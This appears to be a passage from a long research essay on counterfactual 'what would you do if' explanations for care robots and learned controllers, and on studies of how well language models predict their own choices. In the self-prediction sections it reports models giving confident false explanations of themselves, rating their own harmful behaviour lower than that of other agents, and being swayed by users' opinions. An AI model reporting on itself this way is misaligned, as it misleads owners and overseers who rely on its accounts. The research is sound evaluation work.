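With 30 features, there are 30 ways to change one, 435 ways to change two and 4,060 ways to change three, or 4,525 in all. A program can try them all in a few seconds. Limiting the search to three changes is reasonable, since few listeners could follow an explanation with many more. But a search this limited can't explain some decisions. If four separate safety checks are each enough to keep a robot from moving, no change to three features will let it move, and the program should report that it found no explanation of that size.

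The count rises quickly when features have more than two values. If each of the 30 has ten possible values, there are about 3 million ways to change up to three of them, and the search takes 50 minutes, so programs sample here too. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares ways of finding counterfactuals on budgets of 100, 200 and 300 samples, in settings with up to 17 obstacles. Even if each obstacle could only be present or absent, 17 of them would allow 131,072 scenes. A search that samples a few hundred may well find a change that flips the decision, but it can't guarantee that no smaller change would flip it.

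*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. The program in this test moves bicycles between five docking stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Its input has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. At each step it chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to send, which gives 250 combinations. Ten steps allow more than $10^{23}$ sequences, too many to search in full.

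The team picked 100 situations and tried four ways of finding a similar one in which the program would have decided differently. One was a neural network trained on records of the program's behaviour to turn one situation into another. The other three searched for situations that the simulated system could reach. All four succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

| Method | Time per explanation | Share of features changed | Plausible results |
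|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| Tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search of possible futures | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search of altered pasts | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

The network is fast only because it was trained beforehand, which took about 14 hours according to the paper's table and 16 according to its text. It also sacrifices realism for speed. Gajcin and colleagues counted a result as plausible if the number of bikes at each station, the number lent out and the shortage were all within the station's capacity. Nearly one in five of the network's results broke one of these limits. Networks that generate pictures can make stranger mistakes. In an example reproduced in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a generated scene is supposed to show when a program playing Ms. Pac-Man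 would have moved left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it.

None of the four methods came close to changing only three features. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 on average, and an explanation with 12 differences is of little use. One likely reason is that the search methods reach new situations by letting the system run, which changes many features together. Gajcin had already explained why similarity isn't enough in AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022). Two chess positions can look almost the same even when no series of legal moves leads from one to the other, so advice based on the second is useless to someone playing from the first.

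That argument is weaker when the explanation is for a robot's owner. She wants to understand the robot's choice, and she may be satisfied with "if you had been on the floor, I would have stopped" even if no action by the robot could have put her there. A designer can therefore relax the requirement that the robot's own actions lead to the new situation, and look for small, physically possible changes.

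All these times are for finding a reason. Finding out what the bicycle program would do next if station 3 were empty would take a single call, once someone had set the remaining features.

### Describing everything the robot does

The largest numbers in the first table apply to summaries. To complete the sentence "I call for help when ..." truthfully and briefly, a program needs the robot's action in every situation and must choose among $3^n$ partial descriptions. Methods for shortening logical formulas, such as the one Hayes and Shah used, avoid much of this work by merging situations that differ in one feature. They can still become very slow as features are added, so designers shrink the problem first.

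The most common way to keep the domain small is to pick the features by hand. In *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, Han, Allspaw and colleagues (2019) point out that the state of a deployed robot could be exceedingly large, and that Hayes and Shah's approach handles this by recording only variables that someone has marked as relevant in advance. Going from 30 features to 10 reduces the number of partial descriptions from about 200 trillion to 59,049. But the robot's controller still reads all 30, so each situation described by the 10 features stands for $2^{20}$, or about a million, real ones, and the robot may not act the same way in all of them. If nobody picked "the television is on" as a feature, the summary can't show that the robot fails to hear its owner over the television.

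Dividing continuous quantities into steps has a similar effect. A distance of up to 6 metres has 24 values in quarter-metre steps and 6 in one-metre steps. With three such distances, the coarser steps cut the number of combinations from 13,824 to 216, but they also hide exactly where the robot's behaviour changes, as with the greeting robot's thresholds.

A program can also form the groups itself. Saulières describes a method by Bekkemoen and Langseth that sorts the situations a program faces into clusters and shows people one representative situation from each, along with the action that goes with it. For a care robot, one cluster might contain every situation in which someone is low down, including a woman who has fallen and a woman playing on the floor with her grandson. If the representative situation is the one with the grandson, the owner learns nothing about how the robot responds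 to falls.

A program can check by sampling how consistently the robot acts in situations that fit a description. It draws 400 fully specified situations that fit and calls the controller on each. If the robot does the same thing in all 400, then with 95 per cent confidence it acts differently in fewer than 1 per cent of the situations this sampling method would produce. If the robot acts differently in any of them, the summary should include the word "usually" and an example of an exception.

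Simplification is safest for explaining what a robot can't do. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes methods that explain why a planning problem has no solution by finding a simpler version that is still unsolvable. Suppose a care robot can't reach the bedroom because of the stairs. A simplified model could leave out the furniture, the doors and the battery, which only makes the robot's task easier. If the robot still can't reach the bedroom in that model, it can't do so in the real house. A simplified model gives no such guarantee about what the robot would do, because any omitted detail might change its choice.

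A summary can also cover only the important situations. Gajcin and colleagues chose their 100 from 306 by taking those in which the best and worst actions differed most. This is a sensible way to limit what an owner has to review, but it depends on how the difference is measured. If the measure uses values the robot learned in training, and the training never penalised it for ignoring someone on the floor, the program will rate a fall as unimportant and leave it out.

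### What the question leaves unsaid

"What would you do if I fell down?" might fix the values of only three of the 30 features. The other 27 could still take any combination of values, so about 134 million full situations fit her question. Contrastive why-questions in planning raise the same difficulty. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that someone who asks why a plan leaves out an action is comparing that plan with every plan that contains the action, not with one particular plan.

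Copying every unspecified detail from the present scene takes the least computation, and is what Winfield's robot would do. To find out whether the copied details matter, a program can change each of the 27 in turn. If only one change alters the response, the robot can add a single condition to its answer: "I would come to you, unless I were charging." This takes 28 calls to the controller, including the original one. Changing the details in pairs as well adds 351 calls and would detect details that matter only in combination, such as darkness and loud music.

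Some questions don't specify how large a change to consider. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain reinforcement learning agents, people can ask what would have happened if the agent had behaved more aggressively or more conservatively. They don't have to give numbers, so the program must choose them. A care robot asked "what if you were gentler?" would have the same problem, since half the speed and a tenth of the speed are both gentler but might lead to different behaviour. The program could try several speeds and report where the result changes.

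More computing helps identify which missing details matter, but only the person asking can say which ones she meant.

### Building a simulator that contains the scene

A robot that has to predict more than its first action needs a simulator, and the simulator can only simulate what someone has put into it. A simulator without stairs cannot show what the robot would do if its owner fell on them. Even the bicycle researchers, who started with a complete simulation, had to add a function to restart it from any chosen situation, because methods that search forward need to try different actions from the same point. Wallbridge and Zhang, whose robot simulates whether a person's arm could knock over a can, call their example fairly simple and think ordinary calculation might have been enough. They also want the robot to run its simulations on board and in time to act on them, which limits how much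 detail the simulations can include.

A simulator can be learned instead of written by hand. A *world model* is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen next if the robot takes a given action. In principle, it could predict the next situation at each step of a rollout, while the robot's own controller chose the actions.

*WhatIf* (2026) describes a world model for robots that handle objects. The model keeps an explicit graph of how actions affect things, so that engineers can inspect it, and compares actions by imagining them under the same circumstances. The paper contrasts this with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two learning systems that imagine the future of each candidate action separately. Without shared circumstances, one action may look better only by luck. If a robot separately imagines its owner replying when it approaches from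 the left and staying silent when it approaches from the right, it hasn't learned which side is better.

*WhatIf* also identifies two weaknesses in other approaches. An earlier method infers the chance events behind a recorded run and then replays the run with a different controller, but this requires a correct causal simulator. Learning a world model from records can also go wrong if the records omit something the robot could sense. Suppose a care robot calls an ambulance only when its floor sensor detects a hard impact, and the sensor's readings are not recorded. In the robot's records, the people it called for will have stayed on the floor longer than the others. A world model trained on these records might predict that calling an ambulance keeps people on the floor.

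*Look Back* (2026) reports that *counterfactual* world models, which predict how a recorded run would have gone under different actions, became easier to learn than ordinary world models as the environment got noisier. This is plausible because the recorded run already reveals much about how the random events turned out. For the same reason, the advantage probably applies to "what would you have done this morning?" but not to the question about the fall, which has no recorded run to start from.

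Both papers aim at better robot behaviour, and neither tests answers to people's questions. A world model also has a disadvantage for explanation, because a neural network trained without examples of falls may still produce a smooth and believable prediction of one, whereas a hand-built simulator without stairs fails obviously. Engineers can remedy this with more data by staging falls with a dummy or an actor, recording them, and comparing the recordings with the model's predictions. This takes weeks of laboratory work but very little computing.

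### Where researchers have tested the methods

The critics are largely right about the record so far. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 54 works that explain an action by the features behind it, only five use a counterfactual situation, and the illustrated examples come from Atari games. Only 13 works explain a sequence of actions, while 90 explain single actions and 176 explain a whole policy. An answer about a fall describes a sequence, so it belongs to the least studied group.

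The survey includes work on explaining learned controllers in more practical settings, such as traffic lights, heating and ventilation, power system emergencies, and a robot that operates a lever. But those studies mostly score how much each feature contributed to a decision, which doesn't show what the controller would do if the feature changed.

Gajcin and colleagues go further and write that researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games, which is slightly too strong. Saulières lists work on autonomous drones among the studies of counterfactual sequences. In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) tested methods on highway driving and a farm as well as on two grid worlds and the bicycles, though all five tests ran in simulation. Gajcin also found that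 the new methods scaled poorly to large sets of possible actions. With 50 stations instead of five, the bicycle program would have 25,000 combinations to choose from at each step instead of 250.

Outside reinforcement learning, the tests described earlier took place in a model corridor, an office hallway and a simulated memory exercise with 26 state variables. The results therefore support using these methods with a few dozen well-chosen variables. None of these studies tested a robot's what-if answers in a home, so whether the methods would work there is still unknown. The arithmetic suggests that if they failed, the number of situations would not be the cause.

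### The vacuum cleaner that need not answer

Winfield and colleagues excuse the vacuum cleaner in the IEEE working group's example from answering questions because it has few behaviours. Its imaginary maker, nextVac, intends it for hospitals, clinics and homes for the elderly, and will supply a manual and an interactive visual guide. If the reasoning for excusing it is right, robots in small domains, for which what-if answers are easiest to produce, need them least.

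The reasoning is sound as long as the rules are as few as the behaviours. If the robot's choice depends on five yes-or-no conditions, a table of 32 rows covers every case and fits on one page of the manual. But a robot with only four behaviours (clean, wait, go round, return to base) could choose among them using 30 conditions, and no manual could list all those cases. Warning lights can't replace the list, since they show only what the robot is doing now. A resident can't learn from a light that means "cleaning" whether the robot would stop if she fell in front of it.

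The imaginary company could answer her at little extra cost because its specification already calls for a high-level simulation of the robot for safety certifiers. If the simulation includes the rules the robot uses to choose its actions, the company could put a person on the simulated floor, run the robot towards that person, and add the result to the visual guide. According to the specification, the robot never learns, so the answer would stay correct until someone changed the software.

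### What a faster computer would change

With unlimited computing power, a robot could call its controller on all 1.07 billion combinations of 30 features, then find the smallest change that flips any decision and the shortest description, in terms of those features, that is true of all its behaviour. It could also run all 59,049 courses of events after a fall, so it would never miss a rare one. Searching, summarising and running the rollouts for a single question are therefore limited mainly by computing power, and sampling or limiting the number of changes already reduces the time they take to minutes or hours.

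The same robot would still lack information about which room its owner had in mind, how likely she is to reply, how its wheels grip a wet bathroom floor, and whether its 30 features are the right ones. These gaps in knowledge account for most of the difficulty in interpreting the question and building the simulator. Designers have to fill them by asking people, observing people and taking measurements.

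Running the rollouts with different values can at least show which unknowns to measure first. If nobody knows how likely a person is to reply after a fall, the program can set that probability at 10 per cent, then 50, then 90. If the robot calls for help within a minute in every case, its owner can rely on the answer even though the probability is still unknown. If the answer changes, the probability is worth measuring.

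## How well learned systems predict their own choices

A robot that ran on a language model might answer what-if questions without a simulator or any call to its controller. For example, its owner could ask what it would do if she fell, and the model would write a reply. Researchers can measure the fidelity of such self-predictions by asking the model what it would do in some case and comparing its answer with what it does when they present that case in a separate conversation.

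Anyone who can run a model has no need to ask it what it would do, as Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) concede about their own tests of self-prediction in *Looking Inward*. Asking would be useful where running the model is impractical. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, have in mind long interactions with tools and several parties, which are expensive to set up and hard to measure. A fall in a particular kitchen is a similar case. Tests of self-prediction also bear on the dispute about self-models, because a model that predicted itself well in words would contain a learned predictor of its own behaviour, which is one of the three things people call a self-model.

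### Changes that would flip a decision

In an early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) ran a more exact version of the test, asking models for counterfactual explanations of their own decisions.

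A model's counterfactual explanation of its own choice can fail in two ways. Mayne's summary of *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* illustrates both with a medical case. A model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and would rate him as low risk at 110 or below. "If his blood pressure were 80" is a *valid* answer, because the model would change its rating. But it isn't *minimal*, so a doctor learns little from it about the model's threshold. "If it were 125" is a smaller change, but it is false because the model would still rate him as high risk.

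To mark the answers, the team needed to know exactly where each model's decisions changed, so they built three small datasets that contained every combination of a few features. One had 1,920 people, covering 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model had to decide whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. The team ran seven models on every case, then showed each model its decisions one at a time and asked for a change to the case that would have reversed the decision. They tested every proposed change in a fresh conversation.

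When asked only for a change that would reverse their decision, the models nearly always gave one, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered with the largest house in the dataset in 46 per cent of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97 to 36 per cent. In the table of o3's results, each set of three figures lists income, house prices and heart disease in that order, and overshoot is a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

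| o3's answers | Asked for any change that works | Asked for the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the decision | 100% | about 40% |
| Average overshoot when they did | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |
| Were exactly the smallest change | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91 per cent of one model's failed changes failed under every wording, so an unstable decision boundary was not the main cause. o3 picked the nearest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials, so it could measure which change was smallest. In 30 samples of written reasoning about house prices, another model described the boundary as if it belonged to some other system and never mentioned what it would decide itself. Instructing that model to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate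 only from 21 to 23 per cent. The researchers suggest that training rewards models for knowledge of the world but never for predicting what they would do in another conversation.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. How the team graded them matters more for robots. The team found the smallest change by running the model on every case, which is the direct questioning described earlier. This located the boundary that the model couldn't state. A robot could combine the two methods. Its language model could propose "if his blood pressure were 125", and a program could run the controller on that case and, if the proposal was wrong, discard it before anyone heard it.

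A model has an easier task if someone else supplies the change. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) showed models a prompt and an edited version of it, and asked whether the edit would change their answer. In one example, the prompt was a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 623. Adding a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

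Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts its own behaviour. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, it can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor based only on how often the model's answers change overall. By this measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect, and the more capable ones weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, estimated a 92 per cent chance that its solution to a programming exercise would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five sampled solutions used them.

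### Training on the results of experiments

Models might learn to predict themselves if they had enough examples of what changes their behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collect such examples automatically. They run a target model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model, the investigator, picks out unexpected behaviour and runs experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.

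When explaining a piece of code, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote in 26 of 30 responses that the function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it really returns values from 2 to 11. The investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The renaming tested the explanation that the names had misled the model, and the result supports it with more than plausibility.

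Each experiment then becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was 15 points or less. The team dropped experiments that fell in between. They trained two models on questions about their own behaviour, using about 37,000 questions for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Both models improved substantially on new questions, including some from a different source of prompts, and came close to the score of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversations.

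The training also carried over to a task it had not covered. In this task, a user asks whether the writer of an online post behaved badly, and adds an opinion. The model gives a verdict, then predicts whether its verdict would have been different without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82 per cent of cases where the opinion had swayed it and 9 per cent of cases where it had not. The larger model improved much less, from never detecting the influence to detecting it 11 per cent of the time.

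Claude Opus, a far stronger model, had designed the experiments for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the small model may simply have absorbed some of Opus's understanding, and that a leading model would have no stronger investigator to learn from. They therefore had the 397B model investigate itself, and it also improved. A weaker investigator may design less revealing experiments, but the recorded answers are still correct because they come from running the target model.

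The same group had less success when they trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak models predict the target model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. A robot's owner would probably prefer a full explanation to a yes or no.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, predictions improved in the area covered by the training, but the behaviour shifted, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B whenever its responses to ordinary prompts drifted from the original model's. The penalty kept its behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.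 Such a penalty would still be useful for a robot, since a manufacturer could teach a finished robot to answer questions without repeating all its safety tests.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may be using information that only it has, or it may have learned what any observer could learn from records of its behaviour. To distinguish these cases, Binder and colleagues proposed training model A to predict its own behaviour, training model B on the same records of A, and comparing their predictions. If A predicts better, it seems to have *privileged self-access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison as the test of whether a model introspects.

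In the original experiments, model A did predict its own choices better. Binder and colleagues suggested that it might be simulating itself, much as simulation theory claims people simulate one another to predict what they will do. But they saw the advantage only on simple tasks, and the training didn't help with related ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation from later work, which is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and A resembles itself most. On this account, A can predict itself better without any access to its own workings, because it has the same habits as the model it is predicting.

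Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They report that Li and colleagues, using the same two models, had found that a model had an advantage in predicting itself on a narrower task, in which a planted hint suggests an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that a model may first have to learn how its target generally behaves, which takes more data when the behaviour is more varied, and that any private information may help only after that. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict themselves better and concluded that the gains did not consistently amount to introspection.

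If a model holds private information about its choices, current tools don't seem to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. It predicted the effects of edits no better with any of them than by reading the conversation.

The strongest recent evidence for privileged access comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. Five other models then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. Each did so once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictors' accuracy is $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the explanation's value is

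$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of errors that it removes. A predictor that went from 80 to 86 per cent would score 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

The team then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Scores fell for all five families tested, from a drop of 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. So an explanation carries some information about the particular model that wrote it. It is less clear whether this information is private. The replacement model was explaining its own decision, which it may have made on different grounds, and it had not studied the original model's past decisions. An outsider who had read a few hundred of those decisions might have explained them just as well.

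Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were reversed.

Blandfort and Pawar gave outside predictors a better chance. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates for themselves and for "capable AI agents in general". The scores below are correlations between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

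| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. When Blandfort and Pawar supplied a record of the model's past behaviour, an outside model made better use of it (0.28) than the model itself did (0.19). In the tests of whether models follow a policy while acting as agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so there were individual tendencies to predict. The largest models understood AI assistants better in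 general but were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. If a robot's speaking model has the same bias, someone who wants to know whether the robot would ever leave her on the floor might get a less biased answer by asking what robots of its kind do.

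These results are less contradictory than they look because the studies tested different abilities. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of decisions that the models had just made, using nearly identical cases. Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions across whole ranges of situations. A model may have some ability to explain a particular decision but almost no ability to predict how often pressure will change its choices. An owner who asks about a fall that has never happened needs the kind of prediction that Blandfort and Pawar tested, which the models made badly.

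Running a model instead of asking it what it would do can also give unreliable predictions. In the same study, a program invented scenarios from the same descriptions, and the models were run on them. Their behaviour correlated with behaviour in the real tests at only 0.14, although the figure was 0.56 on one set of tests. Running a robot's controller on an invented fall could mislead its owner in the same way.

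### Editing what another agent believes

If outsiders can predict a system about as well as it predicts itself, engineers can build an outside predictor with parts that people can adjust. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a predictor for simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has preferences among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. A neural network uses a pedestrian's earlier walks and the first part of a new one to estimate how much she likes each place and whether she believes it is open. It then predicts her destination from those estimates and her path so far. To find out where she would go if she thought the café was closed, a user changes only that estimate and reruns the last step.

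Changing a pedestrian's desires affected the predictions much more than changing her beliefs. When the researchers replaced her preferences with a taste for another type of place, between 14 and 34 percentage points of probability moved to places of that type. Marking her destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 2 points.

Doering and colleagues then gave the simulator's pedestrian the same altered beliefs or desires and compared her destination with the network's edited prediction. Halfway along the path, the network's top prediction matched the simulator's choice in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, and its top five included that choice in 33 to 47 per cent. Random guessing among the 24 places would score about 4 and 21 per cent. Even without edits, the network was right only 36 per cent of the time at that point, and the simulator picks destinations partly at random,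 so a perfect score was not possible. Still, the network cannot yet reliably predict what a person would do if she believed something else.

The team also trained a version without the part that infers beliefs, and its ordinary predictions were within one percentage point of the full network's. Explicit beliefs let people ask what would happen if a belief were different, but they did little to improve ordinary predictions. This fits the earlier conclusion that a robot can often predict people without attributing beliefs to them. A network like this might still help with cases such as the woman who crawls towards the telephone. Building one for real people would be difficult because training required a list of what each simulated pedestrian believed.

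### From text to robots

None of these experiments involved a robot. Some robots now use a language model to plan in words, and others run on a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. The results for text give reason to distrust what such robots would say about themselves, but having a body changes the problem in several ways.

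It is easy to check whether a system correctly predicted its own yes-or-no answer. A robot's behaviour is harder to check because the robot produces speeds and joint angles many times a second. The prediction "I would come to you" is true whether the robot stops a metre away from the person or runs into them. Experimenters would have to decide in advance what a prediction must get right, such as whether the robot approaches, how close it comes and how soon, and how large an error to allow in each.

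A robot's actions also change what it senses next. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the model will get all of a ten-step response right about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Feedback can also make prediction easier. A robot that drifts off course may see the sofa and turn back towards it, so a prediction of where it ends up can be right even if the predicted path was wrong. The nearest equivalents in text are long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. On Blandfort and Pawar's two sets of policy tests, models that saw how each task began predicted their own behaviour with correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. They note that this may partly reflect how hard it is to forecast any long interaction.

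The part of the robot that speaks may also be separate from the part that acts. If a language model produces the speech and another network drives the wheels, the language model's statements about what "I" would do are predictions about a different system. Any privileged access the language model has to its own workings would not help with those predictions. Unless someone has trained it on records of the other network, or lets it run that network on the imagined case, it can draw only on the text about robots in its training data, and will probably describe what a good care robot ought to do. A vision-language-action model has a better chance of predicting its own actions because one network produces both speech and movement. But the two may still not match if its makers trained them on different data.

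The experiments on text suggest a way to test how well a robot predicts its own choices. Researchers could ask the robot's language model what the robot would do in a few hundred situations, and what care robots in general would do. They could also have an outside model predict the robot's choices from its logs. They would then stage the situations, using a dummy for any falls, and compare the predictions with what the robot does. Detecting an advantage of a few percentage points would probably take thousands of trials, which is practical only in simulation, but an advantage that small is of little use to an owner. If the robot's own answers were no more accurate than the general ones, its designers could still use the language model to interpret the owner's question and word the reply, but take the content of the reply from the controller.

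## Whether the answers help people predict the robot

A robot's counterfactual explanations may not help its owner predict what it will do, even if they come straight from its controller. Researchers have tested whether people who read such explanations can predict a system's behaviour, but rarely with robots, and the results conflict.

### A trial in an entrance hall

The closest test so far used Love and colleagues' greeting robot, which scores the people in view and greets whoever scores highest. It stood in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. Anyone who walked up to it could take a short test on its tablet, and 115 people did. The team excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once. Most of the remaining 92 were probably science or engineering students.

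The tablet showed each participant a photograph of the robot's latest decision, with a letter labelling each person in view. A program wrote a caption in one of three forms, chosen at random. The first only described the decision, for example that the robot had tried to get Person A to talk to it. The second added a reason, such as that A was looking at the robot. The third also included a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if A had not been looking.

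Participants then imagined someone called Bob in the same scene, 2 metres from the robot and looking at it. They answered a question on the tablet about what the robot would do if one thing about Bob were different. For people who had read a reason, the question changed the feature mentioned in that reason. All participants could choose one of three decisions or "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0.

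| Caption | People | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Description and reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Description, reason and counterfactual statement | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Guessing at random among the three decisions would average −0.33, and every group did better than that. But two groups scored barely more than they would have if everyone had answered "I don't know".

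Love and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people predict the robot and that adding the counterfactual statement removed the benefit. They report both effects as statistically significant. The raw scores do not support so firm a conclusion. The standard error of the gap between the first two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94^2}{30} + \frac{0.89^2}{31}} \approx 0.23,$$

and the gap itself is only 0.17. The gap between the two groups that read a reason is 0.20, with almost the same standard error. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rely on it, and these are both less than one.

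The group that read only a reason gave about seven more right answers than wrong ones, while the group that also read a counterfactual statement gave about one more right answer than wrong. If three people in the reason-only group had answered wrong instead of right, the groups would have tied.

The published statistics are hard to reconcile with these scores. In a simple comparison of two group means, the F statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, squared. For the two groups that read a reason, that comes to about 0.8, but the paper reports 6.62. The paper describes its analysis as a logistic regression, which does not work directly on the means, so the figures need not match exactly, but it does not explain why they are so far apart. Going by the raw scores, the counterfactual statement could plausibly have lowered people's scores by as much as 0.65 points or raised them by as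 much as 0.25. The trial is therefore equally weak evidence that explanations help and that counterfactual statements do harm.

Love and colleagues suggest two reasons why the statements might have done harm, but acknowledge that their data can't confirm either. The extra sentence may have been too much to take in, which is plausible for people who had stopped on their way to a class. It may also have given a false impression of what the robot wanted. For example, the robot might greet A and add that it would have greeted C if C had been more engaged. A reader might conclude that the robot preferred C and settled for A, when it was only comparing scores. This second possibility is more worrying for a care robot, because the misleading sentence is true and checking its fidelity wouldn't reveal the problem.

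Some questions also seem to have been easier than others. People averaged 0.37 on questions about distance, and slightly below zero on questions about gaze, engagement or the robot's confidence in its detection of a person. The reason may be that people can see and judge distance for themselves. The samples were too small to establish this, but it would be easy to test.

The trial also differs from questioning a robot at home. Participants didn't ask any questions; the program chose which reason to give, at random if it had several, and each participant made one prediction about a stranger who wasn't there. An owner who asks what a robot would do if she fell has picked a case that matters to her, and might pay more attention to the answer.

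### Predicting advice about insulin

Love and colleagues note that their result resembles an earlier one in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). The researchers invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, and asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine using it. Some participants read contrastive rules, for example that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. Others read about two similar past cases with different advice, and the rest saw only the advice.

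After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that would decide it in each. The rules made people clearly better at naming the factor, although even people without explanations named it correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. The reported p-value is 0.264, so differences at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time if explanations had no effect.

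So a person can learn that temperature matters without learning what the system will do on a warm day. Most participants who received explanations said they had trouble applying them to new cases, and several wanted to know why a rule existed. Similarly, an owner might learn that the robot's behaviour depends on whether she replies, but still not know what it will do if she groans.

With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) describes two larger experiments by Warren and colleagues (2023), with over 330 participants, in which people predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with causal explanations or none. Changes between categories were also easier to interpret than changes that mixed categories with quantities.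 If that holds for robots, an owner may learn more from "if you had been on the floor" than from "if you had been on the floor for more than 40 seconds".

Together, these studies give some reason to expect counterfactual explanations to help with simple decisions that people see repeatedly. They don't show that hearing one explanation once helps people predict a robot.

### Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

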